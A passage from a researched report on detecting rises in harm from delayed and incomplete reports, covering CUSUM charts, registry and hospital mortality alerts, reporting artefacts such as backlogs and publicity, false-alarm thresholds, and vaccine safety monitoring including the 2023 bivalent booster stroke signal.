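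*Inspecting the quality of care* (Gomon, Sijmons and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar comparison for 25,367 patients who had bowel cancer surgery at 71 Dutch hospitals. The national audit uses death within 90 days, so patients' outcomes reach the chart three months after surgery. The charts that used survival times were always faster, and for deaths they mostly flagged the same hospitals as the other methods. For length of hospital stay, however, these charts flagged more than half of the hospitals, which gives an inspector little help in deciding where to look first.

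Thresholds for both charts have to come from simulation. Gomon, Fiocco and colleagues (2023) provide free software for this in *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R*.

### Registers without reliable causes of death

A cancer register may record that a patient died but not whether cancer was the cause. Tran, Kvaløy and Kørner (2026), in *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs*, therefore divide each patient's hazard into two parts. The population hazard comes from national life tables for people of the same age and sex. The excess hazard is the additional risk due to the disease, and the CUSUM looks for a change only in this part. If ρ is the assumed size of the change, each death scores

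ln[(population hazard + ρ × excess hazard) ÷ (population hazard + excess hazard)]

While patients are at risk, the chart falls by (ρ − 1) times the excess hazard they accumulate. If ρ is 2, a death scores 0.69 when the patient is young and has almost no risk from other causes. It scores only 0.10 when the patient is old and other causes make up nine-tenths of the hazard, because such a death is weak evidence about the cancer.

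Tran and colleagues simulated registers with 250 or 3,700 new patients a year and set thresholds to give a 5% chance of a false alarm. They monitored the smaller register for ten years and the larger one for five. The table shows how often the chart detected a rise in the excess hazard.

| New patients a year | Rise | All patients, from the start | All patients, from halfway | New patients only, from halfway |
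|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 10% | 59.8% | 37.8% | 21.4% |
| 250 | 20% | 96.8% | 84.0% | 54.1% |
| 3,700 | 5% | 57.6% | 37.1% | 10.1% |
| 3,700 | 10% | 98.5% | 92.5% | 42.0% |

These rises are much smaller than a doubling. Even so, a rise that affects only new patients is far harder to detect, because earlier patients continue to die at the old rate.

These simulations assumed that the baseline was known exactly. When the researchers estimated it from past data using a model of the right form, the average chance of a false alarm over five years was 5.7% instead of 5%. The average chance was 10.2% when they fitted a smooth curve to a hazard that changed in steps.

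They then applied the method to Norwegian bowel cancer patients, using each decade as the baseline for the next. From 1980 to 2020, every chart designed to detect a proportional fall in the excess hazard signalled an improvement, and the chart for a 5% rise never signalled. But among patients over 50, there was no sign of improvement in the first half of the 1990s. The analysis was retrospective, so it did not test how well the method works when records arrive late.

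### When the register is late

Survival charts normally assume that a patient with no recorded death is still alive. If deaths reach the register late, some dead patients are counted as survivors, and the chart can fall during a real rise in deaths. In the invented example, treating every case without a report as safe would lower the newest cohort's score at the end of week 8 from +0.77 to 4 ln 2 − 10, or −7.2.

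Tran and colleagues adjust each patient's time at risk to match how the register works. If a register records patients only after they die or their follow-up ends, they enter the calculation at that point. If it adds new patients once a year, they enter at the next update, along with their earlier follow-up. If it updates all its records at intervals, the analyst calculates the chart for the whole period since the last update. With annual updates in January, an alarm due in February would come 11 months late.

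These adjustments assume the records are complete after each update. If some deaths take longer than others to reach the register, the hazard must describe the time until the report arrives instead of the time until death, as F does in the cohort rule.

### England's hospital mortality alerts

Imperial College London has run a national alarm system based on the risk-adjusted CUSUM since 2007. Each month the system checks deaths in 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at about 135 hospital trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals. The system was critical in triggering the first investigation into Stafford Hospital, which found severe failings in emergency care, according to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018). Several of these researchers belong to the group that runs the system.

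To find out whether deaths fell after alerts, the researchers examined the 255 alerts generated between January 2011 and November 2013. The unit had sent 203 of these to hospitals, withholding repeat alerts and those based on very few expected deaths. After removing further repeats and trusts with too little follow-up, the researchers analysed 172 alerts at 93 trusts.

They used an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before an event with the level and trend afterwards. The outcome was the relative risk of death, which is observed deaths divided by the deaths expected for those patients. A typical hospital received its letter three months after the CUSUM crossed the threshold, and the regulator finished its investigation after nine months. The researchers therefore expected no benefit for nine months and left that period out of the model.

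The relative risk rose by 5% a month in the year before an alert. It fell by 61% over the next nine months and reached the expected level within 18 months of the alert. Much of the fall came too early for the letters to have caused it. In the three months before an alert, the affected group of patients had an average of 3.77 deaths a month, when 1.99 were expected. In the next three months it had 2.49, when 1.93 were expected. About two-thirds of the excess had therefore disappeared before a typical hospital received its letter.

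One explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency for extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The CUSUM signals after a run of bad months, and if some of those deaths were due to chance, the next months will usually be better even if the hospital does nothing.

Cecil and colleagues estimated how many alerts chance alone could have produced. There were 16,470 CUSUMs (135 × 122), each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year, which gives about 16 false alarms a year and 49 over three years, or 19% of the 255 alerts. The true share could be higher, because the calculation assumes that all trusts have the same underlying mortality. At a trust where mortality is always somewhat above average, a smaller chance increase is enough to cross the threshold.

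Hospitals may also have noticed the deaths in their own data and acted before the letter came, and visits to some hospitals supported this. In that case the improvement would be real, but the alert would not have caused it. Many trusts also corrected their records after an alert. But the researchers found that for heart attack and sepsis alerts, these corrections had raised the relative risk by 1% to 5%, so they could not explain the fall.

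The study had no comparison group, because other trusts did not have alerts on the same dates and other groups of patients in the same trust might have shared the same problem. The researchers concluded that they could not attribute the fall in deaths to the alerts, and called for simulations to measure how much of the fall would come from regression to the mean.

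## Rises in reports that are not rises in harm

The number of reports depends on more than severity. For one cohort, the expected number that arrive k weeks after the cases is

cases × p × r × π(k)

Here p and π(k) mean the same as before, and r is the share of serious outcomes that anyone ever reports. The invented example has so far kept r at 100% and π fixed. In practice all four quantities can change, and a change in any of the other three may trigger an alarm meant to detect a rise in severity.

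### Faster reporting

Suppose a new form speeds up reporting for all cases from week 6 onwards. Half of a cohort's reports now arrive in the same week, then 25%, 15% and 10% over the next three weeks. The severity rate is still 2%, so each cohort still has 10 serious outcomes.

If the service counts reports by the week they arrive, the expected count rises from 10 to 13 in week 6, because the new cohort sends 5 reports instead of 2 while older cohorts still send their usual 8 late ones. The count then falls to 12.5, 11.5 and 11 before returning to 10.

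The excess over those four weeks is 8 reports. Before the change, the service was waiting for about 16.5 reports at any time, which is 10 a week multiplied by the mean delay of 1.65 weeks. The mean delay is now 0.85 weeks, so the service is waiting for 8.5 reports, and the other 8 have arrived sooner than they would have before. In general, the excess equals the weekly count multiplied by the fall in the mean delay.

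This false rise is small and ends by itself. The cohort rule does worse if it keeps using the old delay distribution. That distribution predicts 2 same-week reports from the newest cohort, but 5 arrive, which gives a score of 5 ln 2 − 2, or +1.47. A real doubling of harm would give only 4 reports and a score of +0.77.

The error also recurs with every new cohort. The two newest cohorts trigger an alarm on their own if together they have at least 17 reports. They average 7 reports and reach 17 in about 0.1% of weeks with the old delays, but average 12.5 and reach 17 in 13% of weeks with the new ones. This higher rate continues until the service updates the delay distribution.

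To find out what has happened, the service can compare old and new cohorts the same length of time after their cases began.

| Age of cohort | Usual reports so far | Faster reporting, same risk | Usual delays, doubled risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same week | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 week later | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 2 weeks later | 7.5 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 weeks later | 9 | 10 | 18 |
| 4 weeks later | 10 | 10 | 20 |

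Faster reporting produces an excess of reports that shrinks as the cohort ages, whereas a real doubling of harm keeps the count at twice the usual number for the cohort's age. The two cannot be told apart in the newest cohort, because the expected counts of 4 and 5 reports are too close. Two weeks later, the expected counts are 15 for a real doubling and 9 for faster reporting, which are much easier to distinguish.

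The service can also guard against any change in delays by setting F to 1 for every cohort, as if all the reports had arrived. The reports so far can never exceed the eventual total, so this rule never signals before a CUSUM with no reporting delay would, and its ARL is at least as long. It should leave out cohorts less than two weeks old, because their missing reports would count as evidence against a rise. After a real doubling, the expected evidence is then 0.40 at the third weekly update, 2.87 at the fourth and 6.74 at the fifth, when it passes the threshold of 4.64. This is two weeks later than the cohort rule with the correct delays, and 20 extra serious outcomes occur in those two weeks.

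### Updating the delay distribution

Re-estimating the delays avoids that permanent loss of speed but takes time. Noufaily and colleagues found that delays for some organisms had changed over ten years, and not all in the same way. They therefore estimate delays using only complete cohorts from about the past year, which suits a slow drift better than a sudden change.

If the service in the example estimates the same-week share from its latest ten complete cohorts, the first faster cohort enters the estimate at the end of week 10, and slower ones remain in it until week 19. With five cohorts, the slower ones remain only until week 14, but the estimate then uses only about 50 reports, so an estimated share of 20% has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points.

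Höhle and an der Heiden slightly improved their Bayesian nowcasts of the German *E. coli* outbreak of 2011 by estimating delays from only the latest 25 days. They call such a window a compromise between using recent events and having enough of them. A service that knows when its procedures changed can build that date into its model, as they did in a fuller version of theirs, but it will not always know when a hospital or court has changed its procedures.

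### Backlogs and batch uploads

When a backlog clears, many delayed reports arrive together. Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) describes a technical fault that left 15,841 cases out of the daily figures between 25 September and 2 October. The New European reported that some files of test results had exceeded the maximum size. According to ZME Science, officials added the missing cases to the totals for the following Saturday and Sunday, bringing them to 12,872 and 22,961. Without the added cases, the two totals would have averaged about 10,000.

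The government warned on its dashboard that these totals were artificially high and gave the dates of the missing tests. Grouping the cases by test date removes the spike. But the fault would also have distorted any severity estimate made that week. Deaths per case would have looked too high because so many cases were missing from the denominator.

In the invented example, suppose an upload fails in week 6 and both weeks' reports arrive in week 7, so the expected counts are 0 in week 6 and 20 in week 7. A CUSUM based on arrival dates has a 36% chance of a false alarm in week 7, the same as its chance of detecting a real doubling in its first week. The cohort rule assigns each late report to its own cohort, so its expected counts are back to normal by the end of week 7, but it could easily miss a real rise while the upload is down.

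This remedy requires the original dates. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* reports that Johns Hopkins University tried to move large backlogs of deaths back to their true dates when it knew them, but some anomalies remained in the final data.

### Publicity

In 2017 New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. In February and April 2018 newspapers published stories about patients who blamed it for side effects, and television news covered the subject from September to November. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted side-effect reports to the national monitoring centre. The centre received 6 a month before the coverage, 25.5 a month during the newspaper stories and 79.25 a month during the television coverage.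 Reports fell back to around the earlier level after each wave of coverage.

The researchers also checked whether people were reporting the symptoms they had heard about on television. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the programmes had mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month, while reports of dizziness, which they had not mentioned, rose from 0.2 to 7. The larger rise in reports of suicidal thoughts suggests that publicity influenced which symptoms people reported, but the rise in both suggests that coverage encourages reporting in general.

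MacKrill and colleagues attribute the increase to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects notice more symptoms or blame the medicine for ordinary ones. The counts cannot distinguish this effect from patients reporting existing problems for the first time. The researchers cite estimates that national databases receive fewer than 10% of adverse reactions, so reports could rise more than tenfold without any new reactions. They also worry that the coverage may have increased suicidal thoughts, in which case some of the rise reflected real harm that the tablets did not cause.

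Case dates and severity can help show whether publicity caused a rise in reports. If a news story leads people to report cases from months ago, grouping by case date puts those reports in old cohorts, where the service expects no new reports. If the extra reports are mostly mild, the number of reported deaths or hospital admissions will not rise with the total. Neither check helps when publicity makes people more likely to report recent, serious harm. Media coverage can have a similar effect on databases of AI incidents, where it is even harder to check because many reports begin as news stories.

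### Wider definitions and growing exposure

When a service starts counting unconfirmed serious outcomes as well as confirmed ones, the count rises immediately. A wider definition of a case usually lowers measured severity, because it brings in milder cases. Lipsitch and colleagues note that a "case" can mean anyone infected or only someone with symptoms, and that those reporting fatality figures rarely state how long after infection a death still counts. To check for this kind of effect, the service can classify the same reports under both the old and new definitions for several weeks. If the count rises only under the new definition, the change in definition is responsible.

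Exposure is the amount of use or contact that could lead to harm. If exposure grows by 5% a week while the service keeps a fixed baseline of 10 reports, the expected count passes 14.4 after eight weeks. The CUSUM then tends to climb even though the risk per case is unchanged. The cohort rule avoids this if the service can count the cases in each cohort and sets the baseline at 2% of them.

After news broke in March 2021 of rare blood clots in the brain following COVID-19 vaccination, more people came to the neurologists' emergency room in Essen, Germany, with headaches. The publicity could explain the rise, but more people were also being vaccinated each week. To separate the two effects, *Media coverage of COVID-19 vaccination-associated cerebral venous sinus thrombosis* compared the weekly visits with local vaccination rates.

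A rate can also rise because its denominator, the measure of exposure, falls. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* describes an indicator based on the share of outpatient visits that involved COVID-like illness. The indicator spiked around Thanksgiving and New Year, when people put off routine appointments and the total number of visits fell.

### When severe outcomes arrive first

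Some systems lack a full list of cases, so they divide serious outcomes by all the outcomes known so far. This overestimates severity if reports of deaths or hospital admissions arrive sooner than reports that people are well.

Suppose that, in the invented example, reports of serious outcomes arrive with the usual delays, but only 10% of reports on the other 490 outcomes arrive in the same week, followed by 25%, 30%, 20% and 15% in the next four weeks.

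| Age of cohort | Serious outcomes known | Other outcomes known | Apparent severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same week | 2 | 49 | 3.9% |
| 1 week later | 5 | 171.5 | 2.8% |
| 2 weeks later | 7.5 | 318.5 | 2.3% |
| 3 weeks later | 9 | 416.5 | 2.1% |
| 4 weeks later | 10 | 490 | 2.0% |

Each new cohort's risk appears to have nearly doubled, but the apparent rise fades as the cohort ages. Dividing by all cases in the cohort and allowing for the delay in serious reports removes the error. Without a count of cases, the service can still compare cohorts at the same age, because the error is the same for each as long as reporting delays don't change. The fading distinguishes this error from preferential ascertainment of severe cases, which makes severity look too high at any cohort age.

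### When slower reporting hides a real rise

A crisis can overload the people who report it. Suppose the risk in the example doubles in week 6, but reports on the new cases also slow down. Only 10% now arrive in the same week, with 15%, 15%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 10% arriving in the six weeks after that. The expected weekly counts by arrival date are 10, 10 and 10.5 in weeks 6 to 8, so the increase barely shows. They then rise to 13, 16, 18 and 20 in weeks 9 to 12.

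With the old delay distribution, the cohort rule's expected evidence passes the threshold at the eighth update, instead of the third as it would have if delays had not changed. During those five weeks, 50 extra serious outcomes occur. Counting reports by arrival date is one week faster here, because the cohort rule counts the missing recent reports as evidence that nothing is wrong.

During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in Liberia, the UN Ebola Crisis Centre's *External Situation Report* (2014) of 2 October listed only five new confirmed cases that week in the capital, Monrovia. WHO still judged that the situation was getting worse, because health workers and laboratory staff described widespread under-reporting. A week later, the *External Situation Report* (2014) from UNMEER, the UN's Ebola mission, listed about 200 probable and suspected cases in Monrovia over three weeks, but few confirmed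 ones. Staff were slow to match laboratory results with patients' records.

By the end of October 2014, reports were overstating the growth of the Ebola epidemic rather than understating it. WHO's total for the whole epidemic jumped from 10,141 to 13,703 cases within days because old cases had been added, MyJoyOnline reported. The UN's *GENEVA / EBOLA UPDATE* (2014) reports that on 29 October WHO said the spread in Liberia might be slowing, citing laboratory reports, fewer burials and more empty hospital beds. TIME reported that a local Red Cross branch had collected 175 bodies in a week, down from more than 300 in mid-October. Data on burials and beds were useful because they did not depend on the same overloaded reporting system, but health workers warned that the situation in rural areas was still hard to judge.

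### What the reports alone cannot settle

Suppose people report only half of all serious outcomes, so the true severity rate behind the usual 10 reports is 4%. Publicity then leads them to report every one, with the same delays as before. Each cohort now produces 20 reports, as it would if severity had doubled and reporting had not changed. Every cell of the reporting triangle has the same expected value in both situations, so waiting for more reports does not help distinguish them. An uncounted doubling in exposure would also produce the same expected values.

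A count of exposure solves the second problem. To solve the first, the service needs outcome data that do not depend on anyone's decision to report. France had such data when a new formula of the thyroid medicine Levothyrox replaced the old one in 2017. The active ingredient was the same, but complaints and media coverage surged that summer, and an estimated 1.43% of users eventually reported side effects. *Patient involvement in pharmacovigilance* found that patients' reports, unlike those from health professionals, peaked that year, partly because of this medicine.

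Dray-Spira, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Conséquences du passage à la nouvelle formule du Lévothyrox en France*, used national health insurance records to compare 1,037,553 people who received the new formula in 2017 with as many similar people who had received the old one in 2016. They found no increase in deaths or hospital stays. Medical consultations rose by 2%, mostly between August and October 2017, regardless of the month patients started the new formula. A direct effect of the tablets would more likely have followed each patient's starting date, so the timing fits the publicity better.

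The researchers also followed almost 250,000 people who took diabetes tablets but not Levothyrox, to allow for other changes between the two years. Sick leave of at least a week rose by 2% among Levothyrox users and by a similar amount in this comparison group. Use of benzodiazepines, a type of tranquilliser, fell by 2% among Levothyrox users and by 6% in the comparison group. Without the comparison group, the fall among Levothyrox users would have looked like an improvement, even though their use rose relative to other patients.

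The study found no evidence that the new formula was toxic. But it could not show that patients' milder symptoms were imaginary, and its results came two years after the complaints. An agency also cannot safely assume that publicity explains every such wave. When a similar medicine changed in Israel in 2011, doctors saw patients with hormonal problems but did not connect them to the new formula because they did not know about it. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* adds that the health ministry heard of only some of these cases.

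Outside data can take even longer to arrive. India released its 2021 death registrations in May 2025. Salvatore, Wahl and Mukherjee (2025), in *India's death toll in 2021 during the COVID-19 pandemic*, report that they contained 10.2 million deaths, about 2.1 million (26%) more than in 2020. Officially reported COVID-19 deaths were 335,004. The registrations revealed a large undercount, but they arrived far too late to be used in an alarm.

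An audit sample can show sooner whether a rise in reports reflects a rise in harm. The service picks cases at random and finds out what happened in each one, whether or not anyone filed a report. Lipsitch and colleagues recommend a related approach for epidemics, following healthy contacts of known patients from before they fall ill, so that the severity of an illness doesn't affect who enters the data. Hospitals have done this for exposed health workers where cases were few, but it could not be done routinely in the large West African Ebola outbreaks.

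An audit has to be fairly large when serious outcomes are rare. With 200 cases, the service would expect 4 serious outcomes at the old risk and 8 at the doubled risk. If it required 8 before concluding that the risk had risen, it would miss a real doubling about 45% of the time. With 500 cases and a threshold of 17 serious outcomes, it would miss a doubling 22% of the time and have about a 3% chance of a false alarm. An audit avoids the delay in reporting, but the auditors would still have to wait for the harm to occur.

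## Choosing how many false alarms to accept

The invented example uses thresholds meant to give an average run length (ARL) of at least 104 weeks, but this report has not yet justified that figure. To choose an ARL, the service has to compare the consequences of false alarms with those of detecting a real rise later.

### What a false alarm costs

Suppose that true rises occur r times a week on average, each false alarm costs c_f, and each week of undetected harm costs c_d. False alarms occur about once per ARL. The detection delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL and is roughly ln(ARL) ÷ D, where D is the information gained each week after a rise. The average weekly cost is therefore

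c_f ÷ ARL + r × c_d × ln(ARL) ÷ D

A longer ARL lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its derivative is zero:

−c_f ÷ ARL² + r × c_d ÷ (D × ARL) = 0

ARL = c_f × D ÷ (r × c_d)

In the example, D is 3.86. Suppose the risk doubles about once every 208 weeks, or four years. If a false alarm is as bad as one day of undetected harm, the best ARL is 3.86 × 208 ÷ 7, or about 115 weeks. If it is as bad as two weeks of undetected harm, the best ARL is about 1,600 weeks. Each week of doubled risk leads to 10 extra serious outcomes, so a manager who chooses 1,600 weeks treats one false alarm as equivalent to 20 extra serious outcomes.

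The ARL only needs to be roughly right. Setting it ten times too long adds the equivalent of about 2.5 days of undetected harm per true rise. Setting it ten times too short adds about 12 days, because false alarms become ten times as frequent but detection speeds up only slightly. A service unsure how to weigh false alarms against late detection should therefore lean towards a longer ARL.

A constant reporting delay of L weeks adds r × c_d × L to the weekly cost. This term does not depend on the ARL, so the best ARL stays the same. With the cohort rule, late reports add about 1.65 weeks to the detection delay, or 16.5 extra serious outcomes per rise, whatever the threshold. Lowering the threshold to compensate would increase the weekly cost, because the added false alarms would outweigh the reduction in harm.

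This result is only approximate when the alarm comes early. At the third weekly update, the cohort rule gains 2.90 units of evidence instead of 3.86, because the newest cohorts are incomplete. For a false alarm as bad as one day of harm, this lowers the best ARL from 115 weeks to about 86. Reports that never arrive have a larger effect. If people report only half of all serious outcomes, D and the best ARL are both halved.

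The difficult part is deciding how to weigh false alarms against missed ones. Shauly-Aharonov, Pollak and Plakht (2016) faced this choice in *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level*, where they used the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic to monitor blood potassium in 195 patients after heart attacks. They scored each threshold by a weighted average of its sensitivity (among patients who died, the share for whom it gave an alarm) and its specificity (among survivors, the share for whom it did not).

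For patients whose successive readings were correlated, weighting sensitivity and specificity equally gave a threshold of 101, with 73% sensitivity and 53% specificity. Putting 60% of the weight on sensitivity lowered the threshold to 73, raised sensitivity to 82% and cut specificity to 43%. When sensitivity got 70% of the weight or more, specificity fell below 10%, which the researchers considered unacceptable. They left the choice between the first two thresholds to whoever had to judge how much each kind of error mattered. Unlike the cost formula, their score did not account for how early the alarm came.

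### How often an alarm is real

A manager who receives an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be real. If the system eventually detects every true rise and restarts after each alarm, then

share of alarms that are real = ARL ÷ (ARL + average time between true rises)

With an ARL of 104 weeks and a true rise every 208 weeks, one alarm in three is real [104 ÷ (104 + 208)]. The table shows how this share changes with the ARL.

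| Cost of a false alarm | ARL (weeks) | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Share of alarms that are real | Extra detection delay (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not specified | 104 | 39% | 33% | 0 |
| One day of undetected harm | 115 | 36% | 36% | 0.03 |
| One week | 803 | 6% | 79% | 0.5 |
| Two weeks | 1,606 | 3% | 89% | 0.7 |

If one alarm in three is real, the service gets two false alarms for each real one. Stopping the service at every alarm is then worthwhile only if a justified stop prevents more than twice as much harm as a needless stop causes. The share of alarms that are real also depends heavily on how often the risk rises, which the service may not know. If true rises came every 20 years instead of every four, only about one alarm in 11 would be real at an ARL of 104 weeks.

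The false alarm rate can also vary over time. In *Automated real time constant-specificity surveillance for disease outbreaks*, Wieland, Brownstein and colleagues (2007) tested five standard methods on 12 years of emergency visits for respiratory illness at a children's hospital. The methods' specificity almost always varied with the day of the week, the month or the year. The researchers argue that staff cannot interpret an alarm without knowing the false alarm rate on that day.

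In the example, suppose three-quarters of the false alarms came in the winter half of the year, while true rises were equally likely in either half. The overall ARL would still be 104 weeks, but only a quarter of winter alarms would be real, compared with half of summer alarms. Wieland and colleagues corrected the problem by modelling how much the number of visits varied as well as its average. This kept the specificity constant and usually detected simulated outbreaks earlier.

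Past records make it hard to check how many alarms were real. In *Analytic Biosurveillance Methods for Resource-Limited Settings*, Burkom, Elbert and colleagues (2014) write "background alarm" instead of "false alarm" because many alerts are never investigated. They tested their software on almost 19 years of dengue reports from the Philippines, but had no exact record of when outbreaks had occurred, so they had to pick out 96 outbreaks by looking at the data. When an investigation finds nothing, the alarm may be false, or the investigators may have missed the cause.

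### Watching fifty streams

Suppose the service monitors fifty clinics, each with 500 cases a week and its own alarm with an average run length (ARL) of 104 weeks between false alarms. The service will get a false alarm about every two weeks. If only one of the fifty clinics has a true rise every 208 weeks, the service will get about 100 false alarms for each real one.

To restore an ARL of 104 weeks for the whole group, each clinic needs an ARL of 5,200 weeks. This raises each threshold by ln 50, or 3.91, from 4.64 to 8.56. The cohort rule's expected evidence is 5.60 at the third update and 9.08 at the fourth, so it now crosses the threshold at the fourth update instead of the third. The extra week results in about 10 additional serious outcomes in the affected clinic.

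The cost formula also supports this correction. If true rises are fifty times rarer in each clinic than the original calculation assumed, the best ARL for each clinic is fifty times as long. But if every clinic has a true rise every 208 weeks, one occurs somewhere in the service about every four weeks, and one alarm in three is still real. In that case the service does not need to raise the thresholds, as long as staff can handle all the alarms.

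The Bonferroni correction, which divides an error limit by the number of tests, does for error probabilities what adding ln 50 does for the ARL. Song notes that the correction remains valid when tests are related but can then be stricter than necessary. If the same holiday or late upload affects many clinics, their false alarms will tend to occur together, and the group will have fewer separate false alarms than the calculation suggests.

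If the service divides its original 500 weekly cases among fifty wards, each ward supplies only one-fiftieth of the information. With the higher threshold, it would take about 111 weeks to detect a doubling of serious outcomes in one ward. The combined count would hardly help, because it would rise only from 10 serious outcomes a week to 10.2. Splitting the data is useful only if each part has enough cases to show a rise of its own.

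### A limit for the whole monitoring period

The ARL suits a system that runs indefinitely. Vaccine safety programmes usually monitor a new product for a planned period and instead limit the chance of any false signal during that time, typically to 5%. If false alarms are equally likely every week, a 5% limit over 104 weeks corresponds to an ARL of about 2,000 weeks. An ARL of 104 weeks would give a 63% chance of a false alarm over those 104 weeks.

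The Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD), a collaboration between the CDC and healthcare organisations, developed the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT) for repeated testing as data arrive. The analyst decides in advance how many expected events the monitoring will cover, then calculates a threshold that gives a 5% chance of a false signal by that point. MaxSPRT uses the same formula as the CGR-CUSUM to compare the number of events with the number expected from past rates. But it always counts from the beginning of monitoring, whereas the CGR-CUSUM searches for the most likely starting point.

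Counting from the beginning makes sense for a vaccine, because any risk it causes should be present from the first dose. It works less well for a rise that starts later. If the risk in the invented example doubled after 52 normal weeks, the evidence from this formula would not pass 4.64 until the eighth week of the rise, even if outcomes were known immediately. The ordinary CUSUM would pass 4.64 in the second week.

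*Rapid Cycle Analysis (RCA) to monitor the safety of COVID-19 vaccines* (Klein, Donahue and Weintraub, 2022) describes the VSD's plan for monitoring about 12 million people in nine healthcare systems. The plan used MaxSPRT for comparisons with past rates, but its main test compared groups of recently vaccinated people. Each week, this test signalled if the one-sided p-value was below 0.0048, where the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the vaccine does not raise the risk.

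The chance of at least one false signal across 104 such tests stays below 5% because each test adds only one week's data to everything collected before, which makes the results closely related. If the tests were independent, the chance would be 39%. For booster doses, the VSD planned only one year of monitoring and expected about a fifth of the follow-up data to be available at the first analysis, so it used a less strict threshold of 0.01.

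How quickly this test detects a rise depends mostly on how common the outcome is. In Klein and colleagues' simulations, the chance of detecting a doubled risk passed 80% in week 32 when one event a week was expected, and in week 2 when 20 were expected.

The 5% limit applies separately to each outcome. The VSD formally tested 19 outcomes, including heart attack, stroke and seizures, and allowed for the number of tests only informally. At 5% each, chance could produce almost one false signal for each vaccine and age group.

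None of these limits accounts for errors in the comparison itself. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* that systematic error can make MaxSPRT's true error rate differ from the intended one, even after analysts adjust for known differences between groups. They combine the test with empirical calibration, which estimates systematic error from comparisons where no real effect is expected.

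The VSD ran into such an error early on, when it tested its methods on older vaccines. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what the researchers expected from earlier studies. They found that recorded seizure rates had been rising over time, most likely because data collection had improved.

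### Late data in vaccine monitoring

For its comparisons with past rates, the VSD planned to run each weekly analysis with a 12-week lag so that most records would be complete and corrected. Any signal from those comparisons would therefore come about three months late.

The main test avoided most of this wait. On each day that someone had a stroke, for example, it compared people who were 1 to 21 days past vaccination with similar people who were 22 to 42 days past it. A hospital that is slow to send its records is slow for both groups, so the delay largely cancels out. But the test cannot begin until enough people have reached day 22, and it depends on the later group having a normal rate of illness.

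A third approach is to reduce the expected count to match the share of records that should have arrived, as the cohort rule does. Jeong, Cho and colleagues did this in *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (2026), using a monthly MaxSPRT for over 43 million vaccinated people. They estimated reporting delays from earlier insurance claims and deliberately chose a period when claims had arrived quickly, which raised the expected counts and made false signals less likely.

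The analysis was retrospective, but it used only the records that would have been available at each date. It would have detected the link between mRNA vaccines and myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, on 30 September 2021, more than five months before Korean authorities recognised it. The comparison may make the method look better than it is, because reports from other countries had already made Korean doctors more likely to diagnose myocarditis.

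The best approach depends on how late the records arrive. Leite (2018) found that three-quarters of records for selected outcomes entered a British medical database within a month, and judged this fast enough for near real-time monitoring. Korean insurance claims can take three months or more to arrive.

### The 2023 stroke signal

The VSD's main test produced a signal for ischaemic stroke, in which a blockage cuts off blood to part of the brain, among people aged 65 and over who had received Pfizer's bivalent COVID-19 booster. The United States had introduced bivalent boosters, designed to protect against both the original virus and Omicron, in September 2022.

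*COVID-19 mRNA bivalent booster vaccine safety* (Shimabukuro and Klein, 2023) reported 130 strokes in the first 21 days after vaccination and 92 in the next 21 days, using data up to 8 January 2023. After adjustment, the rate in the first period was 1.47 times the rate in the second (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.95). The one-sided p-value was 0.005, below the threshold of 0.01.

By then the signal had lasted seven weeks, and the ratio had fallen from 1.92 to 1.47. Part of that fall may have been regression to the mean, as with the English mortality alerts. According to Pink Sheet's *Reassuring Safety Inquiry But Botched Comms Leads To Mixed Headlines*, the Washington Post reported that the signal first appeared in late November. CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced the signal on 13 January but did not mention that date or the number of strokes.

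CDC explained that when one monitoring system detects a signal, staff check it against the others. For this signal, they also checked the data for errors and tried different comparison groups. The most revealing comparison was between vaccinated people and people who were eligible for the booster but had not had it. Vaccinated people had strokes at 1.07 times the rate of the other group in the first 21 days, but at only 0.76 times its rate in the next 21. The first figure is 1.4 times the second, so an unusually low rate in the later period could account for most of the signal.

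A review of medical records at one site confirmed 22 of 24 strokes, and 14 of those 22 patients had received a high-dose or adjuvanted flu vaccine on the same day (an adjuvant is an ingredient that strengthens the immune response). Across the VSD, people who had both vaccines on the same day had 40 strokes in the first period and 20 in the second, compared with 60 and 58 among those who had no flu vaccine that day. Based on the stroke rate in people without the booster, about 34.5 strokes were expected in each period among those who had both, so the first period was only slightly above expectation and the second was well below it.

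Shimabukuro (2023) reported in *mRNA COVID-19 bivalent booster vaccine safety update* that by April the ratio for all Pfizer recipients aged 65 and over had fallen to 1.26, with an interval of 0.99 to 1.60. It had not met the signal criterion in the last ten weekly analyses. The comparison with people who had not had the booster gave a ratio of 1.01, with an upper limit of 1.19. No other outcome had signalled for either bivalent vaccine, and one false signal among so many tests would not be surprising.

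The FDA (2023) later said that the evidence did not support the existence of a safety problem. These data cannot rule out a small increase in risk, and the possible effect of getting both vaccines together was still being studied. But the comparison with other eligible people makes an increase as large as the original 1.47 unlikely.

CDC continued to recommend the booster throughout the investigation. Withdrawing it would also have caused harm. *Effectiveness of Bivalent mRNA COVID-19 Vaccines in Preventing COVID-19–Related Thromboembolic Events* estimates that the booster reduced COVID-related events caused by blood clots by 47% among older Medicare patients, compared with having only the original vaccine.

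### Harms that should almost never happen

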